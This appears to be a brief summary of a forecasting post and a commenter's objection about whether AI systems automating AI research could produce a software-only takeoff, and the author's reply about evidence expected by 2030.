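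The post's author expects some evidence within a year and fairly decisive evidence by 2030. A commenter objected that a takeoff might depend on an ability that people have never managed to scale up, such as learning from very few experiments. People could then learn little from human research about the returns to that ability, and each AI generation that failed to start a takeoff would rule out a takeoff only at its own level of capability. The author replied that early AI researchers will probably work much like large human teams, so low returns at that stage would still make a software-only takeoff less likely.
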